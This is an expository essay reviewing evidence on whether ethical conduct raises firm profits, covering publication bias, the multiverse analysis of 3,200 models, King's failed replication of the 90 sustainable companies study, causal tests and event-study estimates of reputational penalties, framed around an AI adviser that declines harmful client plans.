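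German government bonds show how this works without the complication of company profits. In September 2020 Germany issued a ten-year green bond with the same maturity date and payments as an ordinary bond it had issued in June. Investors accepted a yield on the green bond that was 0.016 percentage points lower. By November 2021 their preference for green bonds had grown, and they accepted a gap of 0.062 points. This raised the green bond's price relative to the ordinary bond's, so it returned 0.37 percentage points more over the period. Both bonds had the same credit risk, so the extra return came entirely from a change in what investors were willing to pay, and later buyers can expect to earn less.

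Researchers have found green stocks doing better than, worse than and the same as other stocks, in part because the results depend so much on the period. Eskildsen, Ibert and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of the True Greenium*, tried 19 measures of greenness and found no significant difference in past returns after correcting for the number of tests. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) looked at ESG ratings more broadly, using seven rating agencies and over 16,000 stocks in 48 countries, and found very little evidence that the ratings were related to returns between 2001 and 2020. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic, arguing that the noisy scores do contain a signal, especially for stock returns.

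### The measure that matters for selection

This dispute over returns has little bearing on whether markets will select for ethical firms or for the advisers they use. A firm can grow by using higher profits to cut prices, hire better people or buy a competitor. A high return to people who bought its shares last year doesn't give it money to do any of this, and if the return is high because investors shun the firm, this suggests that the firm finds it expensive to raise capital. High returns on tobacco shares therefore don't refute the premise that ethical firms do better.

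Investors' preferences affect market selection through the cost of capital. If investors accept lower returns from green firms, those firms can expand more cheaply. Eskildsen and colleagues estimate that for each standard deviation of greenness, a firm's annual cost of capital is 0.39 percentage points lower on shares and 0.19 points lower on shares and debt together. The second figure amounts to a saving of $1.9 million a year on $1 billion of capital. They calculate that the overall pressure on polluters is equivalent to a carbon tax of about $4 a tonne, so a factory that saved more than $4 a tonne by polluting would still profit from it. The economist William Nordhaus recommends a tax of at least $43 a tonne.

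Profit is therefore the best guide to selection, provided that it covers enough years to include the penalties. For decades, any single year's accounts would have made DuPont's decision look profitable. Market value also reflects expected future losses, but only from dangers that investors know about. Using profit as the measure slightly favors the win-win view, since Orlitzky and colleagues found that ethical conduct correlated more strongly with accounting profit than with share prices.

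Stock prices remain useful for estimating the penalty when a scandal breaks, but the abnormal return leaves out whatever the firm earned from the misconduct before anyone found out.

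## Publication bias, choices of analysis and a failed replication

The average correlation of 0.11 between ethical and financial performance comes from results that researchers wrote up and journals accepted. If studies that found no reward for ethics were less likely to be published, the average is too high, even if each study measured ethics and profit carefully. Medicine has clear examples of this problem, called publication bias. Rost and Ehrmann (2014), in *Reporting Biases in Empirical Management Research*, cite a review in which 73% of clinical trials with positive results were published, compared with 41% of those with negative results.

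### How missing studies raise an average

Suppose the true correlation is 0.05 and nine teams measure it, three with 100 firms each, three with 400 and three with 1,600. Each study's standard error, or typical error from chance, is about 1/√n, where n is the number of firms, so the smaller studies' results scatter more widely around 0.05. Suppose also that the lowest result in each group of three is never published, because the team loses interest or a journal rejects it.

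| Firms in each study | Standard error | Results (the first never appears) | Average of the published two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 | 0.0625 |

All nine studies average 0.05, but the six published ones average 0.079. Giving more weight to the larger studies lowers the published average only to 0.067.

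The older check for this problem is to estimate how full the "file drawer" of unpublished studies would have to be. A reviewer asks how many missing studies, with an average correlation of zero, it would take to pull the published average down to some negligible level. If k published studies have an average correlation of r, and the negligible level is r₀, the answer is

missing studies needed = k × (r/r₀ − 1)

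For the six published studies and a negligible level of 0.01, this comes to about 42. Only three studies are missing, but their absence inflated the average by more than half. A reviewer might reasonably doubt that 42 such studies remain unpublished, and wrongly conclude that publication bias is not a problem.

The count tests whether missing studies could account for nearly the whole correlation, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation they do account for. It also assumes that the missing studies have an average correlation of zero. If researchers drop results because they are unfavourable, the average may be below zero, and fewer missing studies would be enough to account for the correlation. Rost and Ehrmann point out that the best-known meta-analyses of ethics and profit, including the one by Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, relied on this kind of count.

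A better test uses the pattern in the last column of the table, where the smaller studies have the higher published averages. Selection has more to work with in small studies, because their results vary more. A regression can measure the pattern:

published correlation = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error) + error

Without selection, small and large studies should agree on average, and b₁ should be close to zero. If b₁ is clearly positive, small studies with low results are probably missing. The other number, b₀, is the predicted result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. Studies that large would have no lucky or unlucky results to select between, so b₀ serves as the corrected estimate. In the invented example, the line fits exactly, with b₁ = 0.5 and b₀ = 0.05, which is the true correlation. The test of b₁ is called the "funnel asymmetry test" because a plot of results against their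 precision normally looks like a symmetrical funnel, and selection removes part of one side.

In real data, small studies may find stronger effects for reasons other than publication bias, for instance because they concentrate on an industry whose customers care about ethics. The correction can also be too large. If journals in the example had accepted only results significantly above zero, the published averages would be about 0.24, 0.13 and 0.07, and a straight line through them would give a corrected correlation of 0.01, below the true 0.05.

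### Signs of bias in the research on ethics and profit

Results differ a good deal between academic fields. Orlitzky (2011), in *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations*, compared correlations by the type of journal that published them, using the same number of observations as the 2003 meta-analysis. The average was 0.49 in journals devoted to business ethics and social issues, 0.41 in general management journals and 0.22 in economics, finance and accounting journals. (These figures include the correction for measurement error, so the one to compare them with is the 2003 paper's 0.365.)

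One explanation is that authors, reviewers and editors in each field favour the results they expect. The fields may also measure different things. Finance researchers naturally favour share prices, and in the 2003 meta-analysis, studies that used share prices found weaker links. The average correlation was positive even in the economics group.

Rost and Ehrmann applied the funnel asymmetry test to 2,263 results from 162 studies. They found strong signs of bias towards positive results and only weak evidence of a real benefit from ethical conduct, and they suggest that the bias explains the positive findings. In their account, the published record becomes misleading through choices that may each be sensible, and they do not generally accuse anyone of cheating. They argue that researchers who expect a positive link work hard to find it and leave unfavourable results unwritten, and that journals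 more often reject the contrary findings that do get written up.

They also doubt that theory gives any reason to expect a clear positive average. Some good works attract customers who will pay more, but others mainly please the managers, as when a company gives to an opera house and its chief executive gets a seat on the opera's board. Researchers usually can't tell which kind they are measuring. And when a responsible practice does raise profits, rivals can copy it, sometimes more cheaply than the first firm did. Such copying weakens the case that markets select for ethical firms, because a practice that every firm has adopted gives none of them an advantage.

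A larger and more recent analysis gives somewhat more support to the win-win view. Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *CSR and firm profitability*, used similar methods on 7,800 results from 512 studies. They found a small positive link, along with publication bias in favour of statistically significant results. This bias is less one-sided than the one Rost and Ehrmann describe, because it can also help negative findings get published. It still raises the average if the true link is slightly positive, because more positive than negative results will then be significant.

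Hirsch and colleagues also found that the link found in a study depended on the statistical method and on whether the researchers accounted for firm size. Links were stronger in China than in the United States, and stronger in industrial sectors.

### Two thousand firms and 3,200 models

Before journals choose which studies to publish, researchers have already chosen which results to submit. Andrew King, now a professor of strategy at Boston University, describes doing this as a visiting fellow at Harvard Business School in *Why Harvard Business School Keeps Producing Research Scandals* (King, 2026). He had an exciting idea about innovation and promising data, and he ran one statistical model after another in search of results that fitted the story. He searched less after a doctoral student pointed out that this contradicted what the student was learning in an econometrics course, and he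 eventually gave up the project. A reader who saw only the best-looking model would not have known how many others King had tried.

Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on Social and Financial Performance*, tried all such choices at once to find out how much they affect findings about ethics and profit. They later developed this conference paper into a journal article, *Building knowledge by mapping model uncertainty in six studies* (2022). They started with six influential articles from one journal that had used the same sources of data but reached different conclusions. In the first, Waddock and Graves (1997) found that social performance went with higher profit. McWilliams and Siegel (2000) replied that the link disappeared once they allowed for spending on research and development. Later authors found a link only among firms that spent little on research, or only among the best and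 worst social performers.

Berchicci and King listed the choices these authors had made: two measures of financial performance (return on assets, which is profit divided by assets, and the ratio of market value to book value), four ways of combining the KLD ratings into a score, three shapes the relationship could take, 96 sets of control variables, and whether to compare firms with each other or each firm with itself. These choices give 2 × 4 × 3 × 96 × 2 = 4,608 models, of which 3,200 were distinct. Berchicci and King ran them all on the same 15,066 yearly observations of 2,024 firms.

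| Measure of financial performance | Significantly positive | Not significant | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Market value to book value | 47% | 41% | 12% |

A researcher who picked one of these models at random would have had about an even chance of finding that ethics goes with financial success, which helps explain why reviewers who count positive studies find so many. A researcher who saw the results before choosing a model could have supported any of the three conclusions.

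Some of the choices disputed in the six articles made little difference. The four scores had correlations of at least 0.95 with one another, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Allowing for research spending didn't remove the link either. The model based on McWilliams and Siegel's work gave one of the strongest positive results, although Berchicci and King used a continuous score, whereas the original only separated high scorers from the rest.

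The choice that changed the answer was whether to compare firms with each other or with themselves. In a comparison of the second kind, the researcher subtracts each firm's own average from its yearly figures:

(profit this year − firm's average profit) = b × (score this year − firm's average score) + error

A firm whose score and profits stay at the same high level contributes nothing to this estimate of b, because neither ever differs from its average. A firm whose score rises halfway through the period does contribute, because its profits may rise or fall at the same time.

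Comparisons between firms mostly showed a positive link. When Berchicci and King compared each firm with itself over time, only eight models, fewer than 1%, gave a positive estimate, and none was statistically significant. About 6% of the models gave a significantly negative estimate. Ethical firms often did better financially than other firms, but a firm did not tend to do better in the years when its own score was higher. This raises doubt about whether ethical conduct causes the higher profits.

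It is weaker evidence that ethics costs money. Most of the negative estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the models all used the same firms, so they are far from being 3,200 independent tests. If chance pushed the estimate slightly below zero in this sample, it would probably do so in nearly every model that compared firms with themselves.

Berchicci and King also asked what a reader with no preference between the models should believe. They gave each model a weight proportional to

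e^(−BIC/2)

where BIC is a standard measure that is lower when a model fits the data well without using many variables. Among comparisons between firms, the models with the most weight showed a clear positive link with market value but only an uncertain one with return on assets. Among comparisons of firms with themselves, the link with market value was close to zero, and the link with return on assets was mostly negative. The evidence is therefore weaker for profit, which matters more for market selection than market value does.

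### The 90 sustainable companies

The most famous study in this field is *The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance*, published in *Management Science* in 2014. Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim compared 90 American companies that had adopted many environmental and social policies with 90 that had adopted few. They argued that companies in the first group "represent an alternative and distinct way of competing for the modern corporation". They also concluded that the first group had significantly outperformed the second from 1993 to 2010, both in the stock market and on accounting measures.

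The reported abnormal return was 0.96% a month for the sustainable group and 0.59% for the other group when bigger companies were given more weight, a difference of roughly 4.5 percentage points a year. With equal weights, the figures were 0.57% and 0.39%. Six weeks after an early draft went online, former US vice-president Al Gore and the fund manager David Blood used it to promote sustainable investing in the *Wall Street Journal*. The published article has more than 6,000 citations, according to *A landmark sustainability study was wrong. Correcting it took two years*, a Trellis piece in which King describes trying to replicate the study.

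The study's credibility depended on how it paired companies. Firms with many environmental policies might already be larger or more profitable, so a plain comparison could mislead. The authors therefore estimated a propensity score for each firm, which is the probability that it would belong to the sustainable group given its size, profitability, sales, debt and market valuation. They matched each sustainable firm with another in the same line of business that had a similar score. A footnote described a strict version of the matching that allowed the two scores to differ by no more than 0.01. Only two of the 90 pairs failed that test, and the authors wrote that "all our results are unchanged" without them.

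King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, tried to repeat the work but couldn't identify the exact 90 companies in the sustainable group, because the original authors had removed some firms after interviews with executives and did not answer King's emails. King followed the published steps as far as possible and arrived at 109 candidates. King then drew 90 of them at random 400 times and matched each draw under four different limits on how far the scores could differ, which gave 1,600 matched groups.

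King could match an average of only 9 of the 90 firms under the strict limit of 0.01, whereas the original article reported matching 88. Simulations designed to make matching easier matched between 12 and 20. King estimated that matching 88 firms once would take about 10⁶⁴ simulations.

About three-quarters of the estimates for stock returns favoured the sustainable firms, but none of the 1,600 groups showed a statistically significant difference. On accounting performance, most estimates favoured the less sustainable firms, 109 of them significantly, while ten significantly favoured the sustainable firms. When King assigned the "sustainable" label within each pair at random, so that it could have no real effect, the shuffled data produced at least as many accounting results significantly favouring the "sustainable" firms as the real data did.

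The replication also has limits. King could not reproduce the original article's method of compounding each firm's accounting returns over 18 years, or find a precedent for it, so the new tests used ordinary annual returns. The most strictly matched groups were also very small. In a typical one, with firms weighted equally, the sustainable firms' advantage in stock returns was 0.41 percentage points a month, larger than the 0.18 in the original article, but with so few firms the estimate was too uncertain to mean much. King's results show that anyone following the published method would have struggled to find convincing evidence of an advantage, but they don't prove that there was none.

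A more damaging criticism needs no new data. The article made six comparisons of financial performance, two on stock returns and four on accounting returns, and gave no significance tests for the accounting ones. It described the equal-weighted difference in stock returns as significant at the 10% level, but King calculated from the published figures that the chance of a difference that large arising by luck was between 17% and 39%. That left one valid significant result out of six. If sustainability made no difference and the six tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one significant result.

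### What the authors conceded

When the journal's editors asked about the 10% claim, the authors said it was a typo and should have read "NOT statistically significant at less than 10% level". The journal published the correction as a one-page *Erratum to "The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance"* (Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim, 2025).

King also filed research-integrity complaints about the matching. The authors then acknowledged that the article had misdescribed their method. According to King's account in Trellis, they explained that they had done two studies and that the strict matching belonged to an exploratory one. They said they cut that study to save space and left the sentences about its matching in the article by mistake. King objects that the description already appears in the earliest available draft, and that no available draft contains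 an exploratory study. London Business School, where Ioannou works, told King that the false description was minor and unintentional. Harvard Business School, where Serafeim works, would not say whether it was taking any action.

The matching error matters more than the missing "not". If the paired firms were only loosely similar, the sustainable ones may have done better because of some other difference between the groups. King considers the results uninterpretable. That may go slightly too far, since the results would still describe how two groups of companies fared, as hundreds of other studies do. But the article's distinctive claim was that it compared closely similar firms, and the authors have withdrawn the description that best supported that claim.

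The *Journal of Management Scientific Reports* published King's replication in 2025. It then published two commentaries, an explanation by the original authors and a reply by King (Academy of Management, *JOMSR volume 4 issue 1 now published*, 2026). In July 2026 King wrote that the authors had admitted both errors, blamed both on poor editing, and declined to correct the description of the method in *Management Science*.

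Discarding the study would barely change the average correlation, which is based on hundreds of others, but it would remove the best-known evidence for the stronger claim that investors could earn a large extra return by picking sustainable companies. Serafeim, who co-wrote the study, seems to have already had doubts about that claim. Berchicci and King cite a 2019 article in which he, Michael Porter and Mark Kramer argued that no study had found credible evidence of a link between social performance and abnormal stock returns.

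## Whether ethics causes profit or profit pays for ethics

Ethical firms are slightly more profitable than others on average, but this helps a scrupulous AI adviser only if the ethical conduct causes the higher profit. Profit may instead lead to ethical conduct, because profitable firms may have cash to spare for things like childcare and cleaner machinery. Management scholars call this the slack resources theory. Or skilled managers may tend both to treat people well and to run a profitable business, without either one causing the other.

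The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when something changes.

| Event | If ethics raises profit | If profit pays for ethics | If good management produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm improves its conduct for reasons unrelated to its finances | Profit rises later | Profit does not rise | Profit does not rise |
| A firm receives a windfall | Conduct stays the same | Conduct improves | Conduct stays the same |
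| Better managers take over | Profit rises if they improve conduct | Conduct improves after profit does | Both improve |

All three explanations could be partly true. An adviser's refusal belongs in the first row of the table, because it changes the firm's conduct without giving the firm a windfall or better managers.

### Which came first

The simplest test is whether ethical conduct or profit comes first. McGuire and colleagues (1988) used *Fortune* magazine's ratings of corporate reputations and found that responsibility was more closely related to a firm's earlier financial performance than to its later performance. That favours the slack resources explanation, in which profit pays for ethics. But a halo effect could produce the same pattern if raters saw firms as more responsible because they had been profitable.

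Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, used the KLD ratings of 469 large American companies to test whether profit in 1989 predicted social performance in 1990, and whether social performance in 1990 predicted profit in 1991, allowing for size, debt and industry. Both predictions held when they measured profit as a percentage of assets or of sales. When they measured it as a percentage of shareholders' equity, the first link was weak and the second was not statistically significant.

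Waddock and Graves suggested a "virtuous circle", in which profit pays for good conduct, which brings in more profit. Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes reached a similar conclusion in their 2003 meta-analysis, as described in Boston College's *Good corporate social performance and corporate financial performance reinforce each other*. Waddock and Graves also raised the possibility that some managers were "posturing", doing just enough to look responsible and avoid bad publicity.

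Ethics scores can predict later profit, and profit can predict later ethics scores, even if neither affects the other. Suppose good management is the only thing linking them, stays constant for years, and has a correlation of 0.2 with a firm's ethics score and 0.5 with its profit in any one year. The correlation between score and profit is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, whether the profit comes a year before the score or a year after it. A researcher would see what looks like a virtuous circle, in which ethics raises profit and profit pays for ethics.

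Reverse causality can also look like a reward for ethics, because profitable firms tend to stay profitable. Suppose firms use their 1989 profits to pay for good works, so that 1989 profit correlates at 0.10 with the 1990 ethics score, and each year's profit correlates at 0.8 with the next year's. The 1990 score will then correlate at 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 with 1991 profit, even though the good works earned nothing.

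The usual remedy is a test named after the economist Clive Granger, which adds earlier profit to the regression:

profit in 1991 = a + b × (score in 1990) + c × (profit in 1990) + error

If b is still positive, the score helps to predict profit even when the researcher knows how profitable the firm was. In the reverse-causality example, b would be zero. In the good-management example, it would stay positive, because one year's profit is an imperfect guide to how good the managers are. The test can also give a positive b when ethics doesn't cause profit, because managers who expect a profitable year may spend on good works before the money arrives.

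### Short and long delays

Meta-analyses disagree about the timing of the link between environmental and financial performance. *It is merely a matter of time* (Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber, 2019) describes two earlier ones. Dixon-Fowler and colleagues (2013) found that environmental performance was no more closely related to later financial performance than to financial performance at the same time. Endrikat and colleagues (2014) found that some measures of environmental performance were associated with better financial performance later, but found no evidence that financial performance affected environmental performance.

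Hang and colleagues then combined 893 results from 142 studies, grouping them by the number of years between the two measurements. They used correlations that control for other factors and excluded studies that judged firms by their environmental disclosures.

| Years between measurements | Environmental performance first, finances later | Finances first, environmental performance later |
|---|---|---|
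| 1 | 0.030 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.110 | −0.058 (not significant) |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.055 (not significant) |
| 5 | 0.117 | — |

On their reading, a firm with spare cash spends it on one-off environmental projects, and the improvement in its environmental performance fades within two years. A firm that improves its environmental performance gains little financially at first, because new processes take time to develop, but it benefits from the second year onwards.

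This is some of the better evidence for the win-win view. If unchanging good management explained the correlation, it should be about the same at every delay, but it varies a good deal. However, the results for different delays come from different sets of studies, so the firms, countries and measures may differ too. Hang and colleagues say that a delayed effect is a strong indicator of causality but not the same as causality. If the delay is real, it is also a problem for an AI adviser, whose client would pay for the cleaner process now and see no gain for two years.

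### Easier credit and weaker rivals

Better evidence comes from events that change a firm's finances or conduct for some outside reason. Attig (2023), in *Relaxed Financial Constraints and Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied laws in some American states that made it easier for lenders to recover collateral when a borrower went bankrupt. Lending became safer, so firms covered by the laws could borrow more easily. Attig compared the change in their social performance with the change at other firms:

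effect = (after − before, firms covered by the laws) − (after − before, other firms)

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share. It can still mislead if the groups would have diverged even without the laws.

Social performance rose at the firms covered by the laws, especially those that had been short of finance. This is good evidence for the slack resources explanation, although scores for product characteristics fell. But a firm that can't borrow will put off even profitable investments, so easier credit might have let firms make responsible investments that they already expected to be profitable. The rise therefore doesn't show that responsible conduct loses money.

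*Fading virtue, flourishing profits* (2024) reports a result that fits the win-win view less well. When a firm's rivals had trouble raising money, the firm cut back on social responsibility and put more into its core business. Its profitability, efficiency and market power then increased. The paper attributes these gains to the cuts, but having weak rivals is itself profitable. A retailer whose competitors can't afford to open new shops will probably earn more whether or not it cancels its charity programme.

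### Close shareholder votes

In the United States, shareholders can propose and vote on changes to a company's conduct, such as cutting its emissions or reporting on its treatment of workers. A company whose shareholders care about such things probably differs from other companies in many ways. But when a proposal gets 50.5% of the vote at one company and 49.5% at another, the two companies are probably much alike, and luck may have decided which proposal passed.

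Caroline Flammer, a management scholar, used this idea in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015). The method, called regression discontinuity, estimates how much the outcome jumps at the 50% line:

outcome = a + b × (1 if the proposal passed, 0 if it failed) + c × (vote share − 50%) + error

The c term allows for any gradual relationship between shareholder support and financial performance, so b measures the jump. Flammer started with 2,729 social responsibility proposals from 1997 to 2012, but the estimate depends mainly on the small minority with close votes.

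Flammer found that share prices rose when a proposal narrowly passed, compared with when one narrowly failed, and estimated that adopting a proposal increased shareholder value by about 1.8%. Accounting profits were also higher afterwards. Labour productivity and sales growth improved too, which suggests that employees and customers responded to the change.

Of the studies of social responsibility described here, this one is the closest to an experiment, and its results support the win-win view. But its finding about later profits is disputed. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of ESG on financial performance*, used the same method and found no significant change in long-term financial performance. They suggest that passing a proposal may be symbolic, which is plausible because these votes are usually advisory and the board can ignore them. The method also assumes that companies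 can't push a close vote above or below the threshold for passing, for instance by lobbying large shareholders in the last days before the vote.

Even if Flammer's estimate is correct, it may apply only to proposals that about half the shareholders support. Shareholders usually vote down proposals that would clearly cost them a lot, so close votes tend to be on measures that are cheap or have a fair chance of being profitable. Shareholders also can't vote against harm they don't know about, and they never voted on the choice DuPont's executives made in 1984.

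Some of the gain may also come at the expense of competitors. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that when a social responsibility proposal narrowly passed at one company, its rivals' shares did worse than when one narrowly failed. The rivals then raised their social performance the following year, especially where competition was stronger. Investors apparently expected the rivals to lose business or spend money catching up. This fits Rost and Ehrmann's point that rivals copy responsible practices that pay.

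### The best companies to work for

The best-known evidence about a single kind of good conduct concerns the treatment of employees. In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, Edmans tracked the shares of companies on the annual list of the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America". From 1984 to 2009 the shares returned 3.5% a year more than expected from four common influences on returns. Measured against other companies in the same industries, this excess was 2.1% a year.

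Share prices help address reverse causality. If companies treat staff well because they are already rich, the share price should reflect those profits by the time the list comes out. An extra return later suggests that investors underestimated the companies' future earnings. Edmans also found that the listed companies' earnings beat analysts' forecasts more often, so the return probably didn't come only from investors' changing tastes. But investors may have underestimated the managers in general, in which case employee satisfaction was a sign of a well-run company and not the source of the extra profit.

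An extra return like this should disappear once investors have read about it. Boustanifar and Kang extended the test to 2020, adding 11 years of data, and the companies on the list still earned an extra return, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Best Companies to Work For are Also Good Investments* (2022). But an average over the whole period is only a partly independent check, because 26 of its 37 years were in Edmans's original study.

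These results give a client that is considering cutting its workers' benefits a good reason to listen to an adviser that objects, but they provide very little evidence about the factory's waste.

### Cheaper finance

Lenders and investors may also reward ethical conduct. Cheng, Ioannou and Serafeim (2014) argued in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Finance* that responsible firms raise money more easily because they are more open and have better relations with the people they deal with. Ioannou and Serafeim also wrote the disputed study of 90 sustainable companies, with a third researcher.

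King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, concludes that the finding is unsound because Cheng and colleagues did not measure access to finance directly. They used formulas from earlier research that predict how hard it is for a firm to raise money. One of the formulas has only two ingredients:

predicted difficulty = a function of (size, age)

Behaving responsibly can't change a firm's age, so by this measure it could improve access to finance only by making the firm bigger. Altiorem's *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, an online summary of the commentary, describes the outcome as mathematically determined by the inputs.

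King used a more direct measure of access to finance, based on what companies wrote in their annual reports about delaying investments for lack of funds. On some versions of this measure, responsible firms reported somewhat less trouble than others. But when King compared each firm with itself over time, improvements in social performance were not associated with easier access to finance, either from 2002 to 2009 or from 2002 to 2017. Berchicci and King had found the same pattern for profit. We would expect this pattern if good management, or some other lasting trait, made firms both more responsible and financially stronger.

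Such comparisons can miss a real effect because a firm's conduct usually changes slowly, while errors in its rating come and go. Suppose 90% of the real variation in conduct is between firms and 10% is within firms over time, and rating errors, which differ each year, add another 30%. In a comparison between firms, 100/130, or 77%, of the variation in scores is real. In a comparison of each firm with itself, only 10/40, or 25%, is real, so the estimated effect shrinks to a quarter of its true size. King's results therefore remove the support for the original claim, but they don't show that lenders are indifferent to responsibility.

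Shin (2021), in *Corporate ESG Profiles, Matching, and the Cost of Bank Loans*, found that firms with high ESG ratings were more likely to get loans and paid lower interest. Shin supported this with evidence from firms joining or leaving a stock index of responsible companies, which can change a firm's reputation. The effect came from banks with poor ESG ratings, which were trying to improve them by lending to well-rated firms. Borrowers also raised their ratings while they were looking for a loan and made less effort once they had it. These banks were rewarding a good rating at the time of the loan, which is a weak incentive to keep behaving well after that.

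### Who pays the reward

In *Strategic CSR*, Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues used 344 studies to test four ways in which responsibility might raise profit: improving a firm's reputation, leading people to return good treatment, reducing the firm's risks, and helping it innovate. Together these accounted for 20% of the link between social and financial performance. Other routes, reverse causality and good management could explain the remaining 80%. The 20% is roughly an upper limit, because most of the studies are correlational and some of the same alternative explanations apply to each step from responsibility to profit.

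The routes with the clearest support depend on people who trade with the firm:

| Who responds | What they do | How the firm gains |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Stay longer, work harder, need less supervision | Lower costs and higher output |
| Customers | Buy more, accept higher prices | Higher revenue |
| Lenders and investors | Accept a lower return from a firm they think less risky | Cheaper capital |

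These people respond to what they experience or can see. Employees know whether their workplace is safe, even if nobody outside does. But a company's reputation depends on what outsiders can see, and Vishwanathan and colleagues note that companies may give to charity to draw attention away from misconduct. A retailer caught hiding a fee might therefore regain some of its customers' trust by publicising a donation.

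Local communities and governments fit the table less neatly. Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that communities can make it easier or harder for a mine to operate, and that governments may regulate a well-liked company more gently or buy more from it. People outside a firm can therefore reward it when they have something it needs, such as a permit or a contract. The people downstream of the factory can reward it only if they know about the waste and have some say over whether the factory may operate.

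Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that wastes less may save money regardless of how anyone outside the firm responds, an idea associated with the management scholar Michael Porter. But an adviser without scruples could recommend the same saving. In the original example, dumping is cheaper, and neither the factory's staff nor its customers have much reason to cover the extra cost of avoiding it.

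## Why the penalty for misconduct depends on who is harmed

Employees, customers and lenders may reward a firm for treating them well, but when an adviser refuses a client, it is usually because the client wants to do something harmful. The third premise is that the client would lose money by doing it. Whether that is true depends partly on fines and damages, and partly on the reputational penalty, R, which researchers have found is very large for some kinds of misconduct and close to zero for others.

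### Measuring a lost reputation

No company publishes a figure for its lost reputation, so researchers infer one from share prices, using a method called an event study. Suppose a company worth $1 billion admits that its accounts were false. The researcher first works out how its shares would have moved on an ordinary day, by fitting a line to about a year of earlier returns:

expected return = a + b × (market return)

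If the line predicts a rise of 1% on the day of the news and the shares fall 9%, the abnormal return is −10%, a loss of $100 million. The researcher then takes away the parts of that loss that have other explanations:

R = loss of value − fines and damages − correction of false accounts

Suppose the fines and damages total $10 million. The accounts had overstated the company's assets by $20 million, and investors were paying $1.25 for each dollar of assets, so the overstatement accounted for $25 million of the old value. That leaves $65 million for R.

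Because R is a remainder, any error in the other terms ends up in it. Researchers can't observe what fines investors expected on the day of the news, so they normally use the fines eventually imposed. If investors had expected larger fines, the difference counts as lost reputation. R also includes some costs that few people would call reputation, such as the time managers spend dealing with investigators.

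### When a firm deceives its investors

Karpoff, Lee and Martin applied this method to the 585 American firms that federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On the day of the first bad news, the average abnormal return was −25%. More news usually followed over several years, so they added up the abnormal returns from each announcement. For the 384 firms with enough data, the total averaged −38%, and their combined loss was $152.5 billion.

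| Part of the loss | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Settlements with shareholders | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of false accounts | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Reputational penalty | 101.5 | 66.6% |

The reputational penalty was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from damage to its reputation.

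These estimates are probably too low, because 190 of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. Once a firm's shares stop trading, an event study can't record further losses. The estimates could also be too high, because managers may falsify accounts when the business is already failing, and some of the fall in value then reflects that failure. But when Karpoff, Lee and Martin looked only at the 194 firms that survived, reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73%.

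### When a firm harms outsiders

Polluters, by contrast, lose about as much in share value as they pay in legal penalties, according to a 2005 paper by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly. The paper covers 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. First reports of an allegation cut the firm's share price by an average of 1.69%. In the 148 cases with figures for fines and other legal costs, these costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62%. Since the legal costs were larger than the loss, none of the loss is left to attribute to reputation.

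Some cases reached the newspapers only when the firm settled, by which time investors may have already allowed for the cost. Without those cases, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share still statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell more when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, but the size of the fall did not depend on the type of harm, so investors seem to have been estimating the legal bill.

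That bill is hard to predict. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) is an earlier version of the study, with 283 cases. Fines and damage awards had a median of $600,000, but a few enormous awards raised the average to $9.43 million. Neither the size of the firm nor the nature of the violation explained much of the variation.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed its findings. It also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases. Share prices fell less in these cases than in the earlier ones, and legal penalties were higher in dollars but smaller relative to the value of the firms. *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Brady, 2018), an undergraduate thesis covering 1980 to 2016, suggests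 that prices fell less because investors who follow environmental issues were less surprised by violations. The relative decline in legal penalties is a simpler explanation.

Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, studied 73 incidents at power and oil companies. They chose incidents that would anger the public without affecting the quality of the firm's products or breaking its understandings with workers and suppliers. They found no significant market response overall. This also helps to answer the worry that R is just accumulated error. If the method produced spurious penalties, it should have produced them for polluters too.

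### Both kinds of victim under the same regulators

Firms that falsify accounts may differ from firms that pollute in ways unrelated to their victims. It is fairer to compare the two kinds of harm using cases from the same regulators. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses British cases from 2001 to January 2011. In that period, financial regulators usually kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits were very rare, so investors usually learned about the offence and its legal cost on the same day.

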